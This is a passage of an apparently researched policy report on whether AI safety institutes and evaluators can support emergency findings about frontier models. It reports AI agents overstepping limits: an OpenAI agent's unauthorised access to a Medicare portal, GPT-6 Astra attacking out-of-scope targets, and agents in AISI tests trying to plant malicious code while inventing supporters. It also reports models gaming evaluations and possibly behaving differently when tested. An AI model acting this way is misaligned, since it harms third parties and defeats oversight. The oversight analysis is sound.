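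Someone deciding whether an emergency was near would mainly want to know whether the acceleration could continue. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. If researchers with internal data and regular meetings with Anthropic's experts kept changing their minds, testers who receive only a finished model have little chance of telling whether the acceleration could continue.

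### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also redacted the detailed description of the data it had supplied, leaving only a summary. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them.

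According to thezvi, Anthropic also withheld relevant material from METR in a small number of cases because it considered the material too sensitive. Bot Mutiny adds that, while the work was under way, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Such a check could have helped outsiders judge whether safety research was keeping up, but the claim deserves some caution because Bot Mutiny is a little-known site.

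Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This is a good argument against publication, since wider acceleration would worsen the danger METR was studying, but a much weaker one against showing the evidence in confidence to a government institute that doesn't build models.

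METR's review of an earlier Anthropic document gives some idea of how much outsiders can miss by relying on public versions. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate just below a twofold speedup, with a plausible chance that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated from private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The numbers barely differ, but if an institute had made a doubling of research speed one of its conditions for an emergency, the public version would have put Anthropic below the threshold and the private version very close to it or over it.

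METR concluded that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

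The August report was also out of date when it appeared. It covered events only up to 15 July, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A month is a long delay for a warning system, even if it is short for a corporate report. The report did include Model 2, which scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. But Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September, after the cut-off.

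Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions whether METR found something alarming. He argues that many of its measures rely on tasks with automatically checkable answers, at which recent training methods make models especially good. Progress on such tasks need not carry over to choosing a research question or abandoning a failed approach. He also points to the timing, two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, when the company might have wanted investors to think its research was accelerating. But Anthropic's public estimate in August was more modest than its private one, which makes exaggeration less likely. The redacted evidence might settle part of this disagreement, but neither Salvaggio nor a government with only the public version could examine it.

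### The Medicare break-in

Developers also control much of the early information about incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files in an Australian government health data portal that is part of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australian officials disclosed the breach on 23 September, about three months later.

CNA gives dates for the break-in and the public disclosure, but not for when OpenAI learned of the breach or when it told the Australian government. Without those two dates, we can't tell how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting. If OpenAI noticed the breach only in September, a legal duty to report incidents within a day would hardly have helped, because the company needed better monitoring of its agents. If it knew in June, such a duty could have eliminated most of the three-month delay.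 The Australian government may also have known for some time before it told the public.

Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks, a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that the breach took months "to be detected and disclosed", which suggests that both problems played a part. She argued that compulsory reporting would work only if companies could also see what their agents were doing in real time. Bot Mutiny offers some support for this. It reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

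The delay also matters for testing, because AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the public heard about the Medicare breach. If nobody had told the institute privately, its staff were examining a new OpenAI model without knowing that an OpenAI agent had recently broken into a government system. Knowing might well have changed which behaviour they looked for. The cyber security amendments that Narayan promised in October would also cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

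### What companies have given without compulsion

Defenders of voluntary access can point out that some developers have let outsiders examine risks from AI used inside their companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot in February and March 2026 that examined the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

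Companies also gain from being tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, which developers can fix before criminals find them. Outside scrutiny makes a company's safety claims more believable to customers and governments, and it may help the industry resist stricter regulation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

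Willing companies can provide help that would be hard to compel. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR met its staff often, collected data for them and commented on their analysis. METR believed that nobody at the company knew more than these two about measuring the acceleration of AI research. A law could require a company to hand over documents, but a resentful company could comply by sending thousands of them without explanation.

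In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed independent evaluators in the company, and on 15 October it announced that it had started. According to CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices.

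Progress with other evaluators is slower. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, but it has only the first level of access and so needs approval to publish. Work with Faculty, an AI company owned by Accenture, is at an early stage, as are talks with Hugging Face. By early December OpenAI had announced that it would allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators", in thezvi's words, a description that could cover many arrangements. METR's November assessment of Anthropic should not count towards the September pledge, because McCandlish said the work was separate from the pledge and began well before it.

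This is a respectable start for three months, at least at Anthropic. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's Anthropic team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR handled this openly, but such conflicts will recur because evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of experts.

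Companies also have the least reason to cooperate when the stakes are highest. A developer gains from hearing about a flaw it can fix in a week, but much less from a finding that it should switch off the model on which its research, and perhaps its lead over competitors, depends. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish an uncomfortable conclusion shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale, but the conclusion did not require the company to stop work.

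Embedded evaluators also do not automatically inform governments. The terms that CNA describes cover private organisations, and the six people with the best outside view of Anthropic work for METR. If they saw signs of an emergency, they could publish their conclusions about the risk, but AISI or CAISI would probably need Anthropic's consent to see the evidence.

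## Can their tests support a finding of emergency?

If AISI had the dangerous model, the developer had switched off its safeguards, and the testers had enough time, they could say fairly confidently what the model can do. To find that there is an emergency, they would also have to conclude that serious harm is likely to happen soon, and the tests give much weaker evidence for that.

### What a test result means

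An evaluation measures what a model can do under stated conditions. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, as long as the tasks were similar to AISI's. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how much work it can put into each task, and raising it can raise the same model's score. AISI also found that raising such limits changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

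An emergency finding also requires judging how likely a person, or the model itself, is to use the capability to do harm, how soon, and on what scale. It also requires judging whether the developer's safeguards and the victims' own security will prevent that harm.

In the Friday case, tests could not show whether a criminal group was about to steal the model, or whether the company's security staff would notice in time if the model reached the internet. Those questions are about people and organisations, so AISI would have to ask the company, the police or the intelligence agencies.

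### The simulated break-ins

AISI's strongest evidence concerns cyberattacks, because testers can safely let a model attack a simulated company network, known as a cyber range. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, and its work also covers chemistry and biology. But nobody can safely let a model help a novice make a pathogen to see what happens.

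One cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to takeover, that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, because nobody was defending the range and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts.

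A few weeks later, Anthropic gave AISI a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

The hypothetical list of conditions in the first section required a model to complete an attack in at least half of its attempts. The April version fails that condition and the May version passes it, but ten attempts are too few to separate them reliably. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would complete three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The result on the second range suggests that the newer version was better, but a certificate based on the first range alone could have depended on luck. More attempts would mostly solve this problem, and they are cheap. A hundred would cost about $17,000 at the typical price AISI later reported for a successful attack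 on a harder range.

That harder range, Zero Energy, took AISI five months to build. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that two models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, since a model with a 75 per cent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

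The doubts about Zero Energy concern the test conditions. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what the public can do with the models. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had automated protection but no security team. It also had none of the cloud services that most organisations use. A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though they had no login credentials.

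Other conditions made the models look weaker than they are. AISI presents its results as a minimum and thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could all improve them. A certifier therefore can't just lower the score to be safe, because some errors make it too high, others make it too low, and nobody knows which are larger.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that they also gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*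 reports that he thought the newest models could probably break into some British organisations by themselves. Zero Energy is a greater concern for a small council with old servers and no night shift than for a bank.

### How close is the harm?

AISI's best-known evidence on speed is its estimate of how quickly AI models are becoming able to complete longer cyber tasks, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. Task length nearly triples in a year at the first rate and grows almost sixfold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and in May AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

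The February estimate of the doubling time is fairly robust. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculated a similar figure of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. However, AISI has few tasks hard enough to test the most capable models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the limit on tokens, so they can't be used to measure how much more it could do. METR also said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Both sets of measurements are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which are the ones most likely to cause an emergency.

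AISI also says that its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well these abilities would work against defended, real-world systems. Anyone making an emergency finding would have to answer something close to both questions. The people who built Zero Energy expected it to last into 2027, but the models got through it the first time AISI tested them. Few people have forecast AI progress well, and a director who certifies that harm is about to occur is making the same sort of forecast, with far more depending on it.

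A capability's spread is easier to predict than its first appearance. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring, so a capability that is under control at OpenAI becomes much more dangerous once an open-weight model has it. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. If that gap holds, an open-weight model should match GPT-6.2 Astra's November results between about March and June 2027. Haigh also expects this capability in open-weight models during 2027.

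A few months is enough time for a government to warn hospitals, pay for repairs and perhaps pass a short act. It would be hard to tell Parliament in December that an emergency was "about to occur" on the basis of a model expected in spring.

The NCSC has evidence of actual attacks. It received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that since September the NCSC has seen a marked rise in attacks that use AI. The attackers use automated tools designed for security testing, often with cheap open models, and exploit weaknesses that defenders already knew about. These reports bear directly on how likely attacks are, which tests on simulated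 networks cannot measure. An AISI finding about a cyber emergency would be much stronger if the NCSC signed it too.

### Models that exceed their instructions

In September 2026 AISI published results on whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the scope of its task. In a simulation with its cyber filters off, the model completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra still did so occasionally after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions.

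These figures are hard to interpret, though they look alarming for anyone worried about loss of control. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval. A human supervisor might have prevented many of the attacks by saying no. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently, which AISI called the main limitation of its results.

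OpenAI's tests seem to contradict AISI's result. In its safety documentation for Astra, OpenAI says the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both results could be true, because OpenAI was describing many kinds of restriction and AISI was testing one kind of attack with the filters off. But if AISI certified an emergency based on its 29.2 per cent result, OpenAI could reply the same day with a reassuring figure of its own, and a minister would struggle to choose between them.

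### The testing incident of July 2026

AISI has seen similar behaviour outside a simulation, during its own tests. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. The institute had run a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, giving the agents live internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

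In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, though the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

This is better evidence than a simulation in one respect, because the people and the software were real. But AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that they were real. AISI's sample was also small, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI did not claim to know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

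The incident also exposed mistakes by the testers. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its task. The agents had also not been told what they could and could not do on the open internet, as OpenAI notes in its own account. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests in real time, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said in an NCSC statement about this and similar incidents that relying on detection after an incident would not be enough.

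A company disputing a certificate would quote all this, along with the configuration error in Zero Energy. It could add that AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer passes the task without showing the skill the task was meant to measure.

AISI handled the aftermath well. It published its errors, warned the people affected and planned an independent review by METR. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI also ran Zero Energy with the internet off. But even if the new controls work, testing dangerous models can still cause harm. If it did so on a large scale, AISI would have to certify an emergency that it had helped to start.

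### The American evidence

CAISI's published results are useful, but they mostly concern narrower questions than whether an emergency exists. In July 2025 it examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. CAISI first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but after further analysis its team built an attack that succeeded about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). A certifier with only a weekend to decide might well have accepted CAISI's first, mistaken conclusion.

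In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability, according to AISI. That ranking is useful to a government worried about competition with China, but an emergency finding depends more on what the model can do in absolute terms. A model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous, and once its developer has published the weights, nobody can withdraw every copy.

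CAISI's chemistry test with Scale AI covered about 30 models. FedScoop reports that they answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best about 67 per cent. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have harmful uses, which is good evidence that safeguards are patchy. But making a chemical weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which a set of questions does not test.

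### How often would an alarm be right?

Even good tests produce many false alarms when the thing they look for is rare. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that an AI emergency has a 2 per cent chance of arising in any quarter of a year. The institute's tests catch 80 per cent of emergencies and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet quarters. The probability that an alarm is right is then

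(0.02 × 0.80) / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.016 / 0.065, or about 25 per cent.

The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 hypothetical quarters, 20 of them with an emergency, and how the result changes if the institute cuts its false-alarm rate to 1 per cent.

| | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 16 | 16 |
| Emergencies missed | 4 | 4 |
| False alarms | 49 | About 10 |
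| Chance that an alarm is right | About 25% | About 62% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm in 20 quiet quarters | About 64% | About 18% |

Avoiding false alarms matters more here than detecting every emergency. If the tests detected all 20 emergencies but also raised 49 false alarms, only 29 per cent of alarms would be correct. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, an institute would probably raise at least one false alarm over five years without an emergency.

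A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it had the same error rates and both tests had to raise the alarm, a double alarm would be right about 84 per cent of the time, but only 64 per cent of emergencies would trigger one. AISI and CAISSI would benefit much less from running the same simulated network twice, because one configuration error could cause the same mistake in both runs.

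Nobody knows the tests' real error rates. Weather forecasters can work out theirs by checking thousands of past forecasts against the weather, but there is no comparable record of AI emergencies. As a start, AISI could measure how often its tests give inconsistent results on the same model.

### One threshold or several levels?

A yes-or-no certificate would not show whether it had a 25 or a 62 per cent chance of being right. For some decisions that doesn't matter. In the first section's example, acting is worthwhile above 10 per cent, and both figures are higher than that. But a minister who shuts down a major company's model will want to know the probability, and so will the court that hears the company's challenge.

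Graded levels would let the institute report what it knows without claiming more. The following scale for cyber capabilities is hypothetical, and neither government uses it.

| Level | Evidence | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model takes over a weakly defended simulated network | Public advice on basic security |
| 2 | It takes over a hardened network that nobody is watching | Urgent warnings and tighter controls at the developer |
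| 3 | It also defeats active defenders, and testers can get past its safeguards | Ministers prepare emergency regulations |
| 4 | There is also evidence of imminent use, such as a theft or an attack under way | Ministers decide whether to declare an emergency |

The Last Ones would put Mythos Preview at level 1, and Zero Energy would put both Astra models at level 2. AISI's published tests do not reach level 3, and most of the evidence for level 4 would have to come from elsewhere.

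AISI's own caution supports the view that such tests can justify only graded advice. The institute says that no single benchmark result precisely measures AI capability. Graded advice can also lead to action. On 15 April 2026 ministers wrote to British businesses about the threat, citing the Mythos tests, and urged boards to take responsibility for cyber risk and fix basic weaknesses, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. The letter came within days of Anthropic's announcement of the model and without any finding of emergency. But it is a weak precedent for asking a developer to switch off its best model, because it asked businesses for things they should have been doing anyway.

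Others can reply that governments always declare emergencies under uncertainty. British law requires a minister to be satisfied that an emergency is about to occur, which is a lower standard than proof. Conclusive evidence that a model can break into a well-defended hospital's systems might come only when it does so. Levels also have weaknesses. A minister who doesn't want to act at level 2 can wait for level 3, and people stop noticing a warning that stays at the same level for two years. The institute would still have to draw a line between each pair of levels, and a few lucky attempts could still move a model over it, though less would depend on each crossing.

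The case for graded levels is stronger for dangerous capabilities. The tests can place a model on a scale fairly well, but they give little indication of whether harm is days or months away, and a bare yes would hide that. For an incident already under way, a yes-or-no answer may be possible and useful. If an AI agent is deleting patient records in three hospitals, the experts need to establish what it is and whether anyone can stop it. AISI's staff needed no forecast on 28 July, when they found malicious code in a public project and shut everything down within the hour.

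## Can governments silence or redirect them?

AISI's staff could end their own tests in July without asking anyone's permission. Warning the public about a company's model is harder, because AISI and CAISI are both part of government departments, and neither has a legal right to publish against its superiors' wishes. Governments can also control them in less visible ways without changing the law.

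A government can appoint an institute head who shares its views and dismiss one who doesn't. It can move the staff who would write a finding into an office that answers directly to a politician. It can cut the budget, or keep it too small for the testers to examine every important model. It can block publication so that only a few officials see a finding. Or it can make the important decisions without the testers while letting them continue their work. In 2026 the Trump administration did several of these things to the American center, though much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources in news reports.

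### An "independent" division

CAISSI is part of NIST. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed in July that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, oversaw CAISSI (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*), and two senators who wrote to the White House in October also placed it inside NIST (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). Raman answers to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who answers to the President. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* is therefore misleading in its 8 November description of CAISSI as "an independent division of the Commerce Department".

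NIST has a long reputation for neutral technical work, which may be what AP had in mind. But no statute created the center, so its director has no statutory fixed term or protection from dismissal.

### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as the center's director on Monday 20 April 2026 and was out by Thursday. The Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), cited anonymous sources who said the White House had pushed him out, partly because officials disliked that he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in a bitter dispute. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department picked someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing the formalities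 of joining.

The two accounts agree that Burns lost the job within days but differ on who made the decision and why. If the department simply changed its mind, it handled the recruitment badly. If the White House removed him because he had worked at Anthropic, later directors have reason to think that their jobs depend on White House approval. Many of the few people who know how to test the most advanced models learned at the companies that build them, so a ban on former Anthropic staff would also exclude some of the best candidates.

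Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The public evidence does not show that he was dismissed, although some people have since counted him as a second dismissal. Raman became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

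### The halt in publication

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the center test their models before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, and the department gave no explanation (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). Unnamed sources later told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had told the center to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by Hindustan Times).

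Trump signed the order on 2 June. The same sources said administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, then told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The center continued to test models and share results within government. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said many agencies were contributing to the President's AI policy.

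The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cyber security agency to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals do the same. But a body can announce that a model is dangerous without explaining how to misuse it, so a halt on all assessments goes well beyond protecting the details.

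NIST published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, and Scale AI published its chemistry test with the center in October, so AP's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. But neither publication is a warning about a leading American model, and a certifier would most need to be free to publish such warnings.

Budd, a Republican, asked on 30 June for publication to resume where possible, although AP dates Congress's questions about the halt to August. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to ask the administration which agencies and officials judge the risk of AI models, what part the center plays, and what standards apply to emergency action (U.S. Senate, 2026). Ten days later Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the missing web page and the halt. He also complained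 that the center no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan included studying them.

These questions show that members of both parties value the center's work, but a letter from a member of Congress cannot force a department to publish. AP found in November that the center was still largely silent.

### Reporting to the White House

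On 12 October, the technology news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser. The report, as summarised by CNA, cited an unnamed White House official, who said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

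The Information also cited an unnamed senior Commerce official, who said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier. That would be around April, when Burns lost his job and Fall took over. If the official is right, the White House shared control of the center, with the Commerce Secretary's agreement, long before it planned to move anyone.

AP gave a similar account in November. Two former government officials said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions. The two stories rely on different kinds of sources and describe much the same change, so it probably happened in some form. It is still unclear whether all three officials moved.

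An informal reporting line is harder to check than a formal one. If the President signed an order putting the center under Cairncross, Congress could read the order and ask Cairncross about his decisions. Under an informal arrangement, a White House official could telephone to ask for a softer finding, and Raman would still be formally responsible for it. Critics cited by AP fear that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, but AP does not report that this has happened.

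### Who decided in June?

The administration had already acted on what it treated as an urgent AI danger. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department cited a national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow finding about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the U.S. Senate letter.

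This is probably the closest the US government has come to treating an AI model as an emergency. It used export controls, and it didn't need a public finding from the center or anyone else.

CAISI was "only peripherally involved", according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before Anthropic took it offline, but their results apparently had little influence on the decision. According to a Politico account cited by Transformer, the officials who discussed the first response were Cairncross, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the head of export controls and three White House aides, none of whom came from CAISI.

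Fall's technical meetings with Anthropic began the following Monday. According to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, which also relies on Politico, he then held talks with senior Anthropic executives about how to restore access. He therefore seems to have had more to do with ending the restrictions than imposing them. Even then, the pressure on the Commerce Department to reopen access came from Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

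Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, took concerns about that company's safety to Bessent. Bessent does not oversee AI testing. Companies that want action will go to whoever can take it, and in June that was not the center.

In the less dramatic case of GPT-5.6, OpenAI limited public access to the model on 26 June after talks with the administration, which later approved a wider release. Transformer says that CAISI was peripheral here too, but much less is known about who made the decision and on what evidence.

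Politicians can properly make such decisions, but outsiders cannot tell whether this order matched the testers' results. If the jailbreak really was narrow, switching off two models worldwide for up to 18 days looks like a false alarm. If the testers had found something worse, the government should explain why it was safe to turn the models back on. A published finding would have helped the public judge which was closer to the truth.

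### Does closeness to power help?

Some people who welcome the center's move towards the White House told AP that it could give the small body more prominence and perhaps more money. After June this is a reasonable hope, since a tester who works for Cairncross may at least be present when he discusses the next model.

AISI's example offers some support for this view. Before the Cabinet Office took over the institute, Transformer found that it had more influence across government than its American counterpart and worked closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. It also had a link to the Prime Minister through Jade Leung, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But this difference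 may be due more to AISI's resources than to its connections, since it had far more money and more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

AISI was also well funded before it moved to the Cabinet Office. Mint's *AI oversight* says the British government gave it £240 million in 2025. The extra £120 million in the autumn Budget came after the move, but several alarming incidents in the same year could explain it equally well.

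Closeness to the White House does not seem to have brought the American center more money so far. In January 2026 Kratsios told a House committee that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. If The Information is right, he has been helping to manage it since about April. AP still put its annual allocation at $10 million in November. A government technology fund had also lent it $10 million over two years, which Transformer counts as an extra $5 million for 2026. Congress controls the main budget, so the White House cannot raise it on its own, but the center's supporters in Congress have also had little success in raising it.

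Being close to a leader mostly helps a body that only gives advice, but a certifier also has to persuade people outside the government. If its officials report to Cairncross, their warning would reach the President faster and be less convincing to almost everyone else. Anthropic would have good reason to doubt it, given that the White House reportedly removed a director because he had worked at the company. Foreign governments would have doubts too, especially after the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers.

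### What British ministers control

AISI's staff are civil servants, who work for the ministers of the day. The Civil Service Code requires them to be honest and objective, and forbids them to ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. It also forbids them to disclose official information without permission. AISI's director must therefore tell ministers about a dangerous model, but may not tell the public if ministers refuse permission. Civil servants also speak on behalf of ministers when they answer MPs' questions.

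AISI is legally part of its department, so anything it publishes comes from the government, and ministers have the final say over publication. Since AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, the Prime Minister has had a more direct interest in using that power.

It is much harder to establish how often ministers interfere. AISI published a frank account of its mistakes in August, soon after ministers announced its move. In September its director admitted to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, which probably displeased the government, since it boasts of the institute's access. These are good signs that AISI can speak openly, but neither was a warning that ministers had to act on at once.

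It is unclear whether ministers have ever withheld an AISI finding. Transformer's comparison of the two bodies describes the halt in American publications and mentions nothing similar in Britain. This is weak evidence that no finding was withheld, because the article is mainly about the US, and a finding that ministers quietly withheld might never reach a journalist. According to Mint's columnist, strict non-disclosure agreements bind AISI's staff, who talk about their worries in private. Such agreements would make it hard for outsiders to find out about any suppression, though they do not mean that anyone suppressed the staff's work.

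British ministers would find it harder than the White House to dismiss a director in four days. Civil servants have employment rights and normally keep their jobs when the government changes. But determined ministers can remove them. In September 2022 a new Chancellor removed the Treasury's most senior official within days of taking office. Moving an awkward director to another post would attract far less attention.

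Staff have some power because they could resign. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has brought strong technical people into government even though private companies pay more. Most of them could probably find better-paid work quickly. If five senior testers left in the same week, journalists and MPs would want to know why, and ministers who valued the institute would have to consider that before suppressing a serious finding. But resignations take time, and former staff would still have to keep the details confidential.

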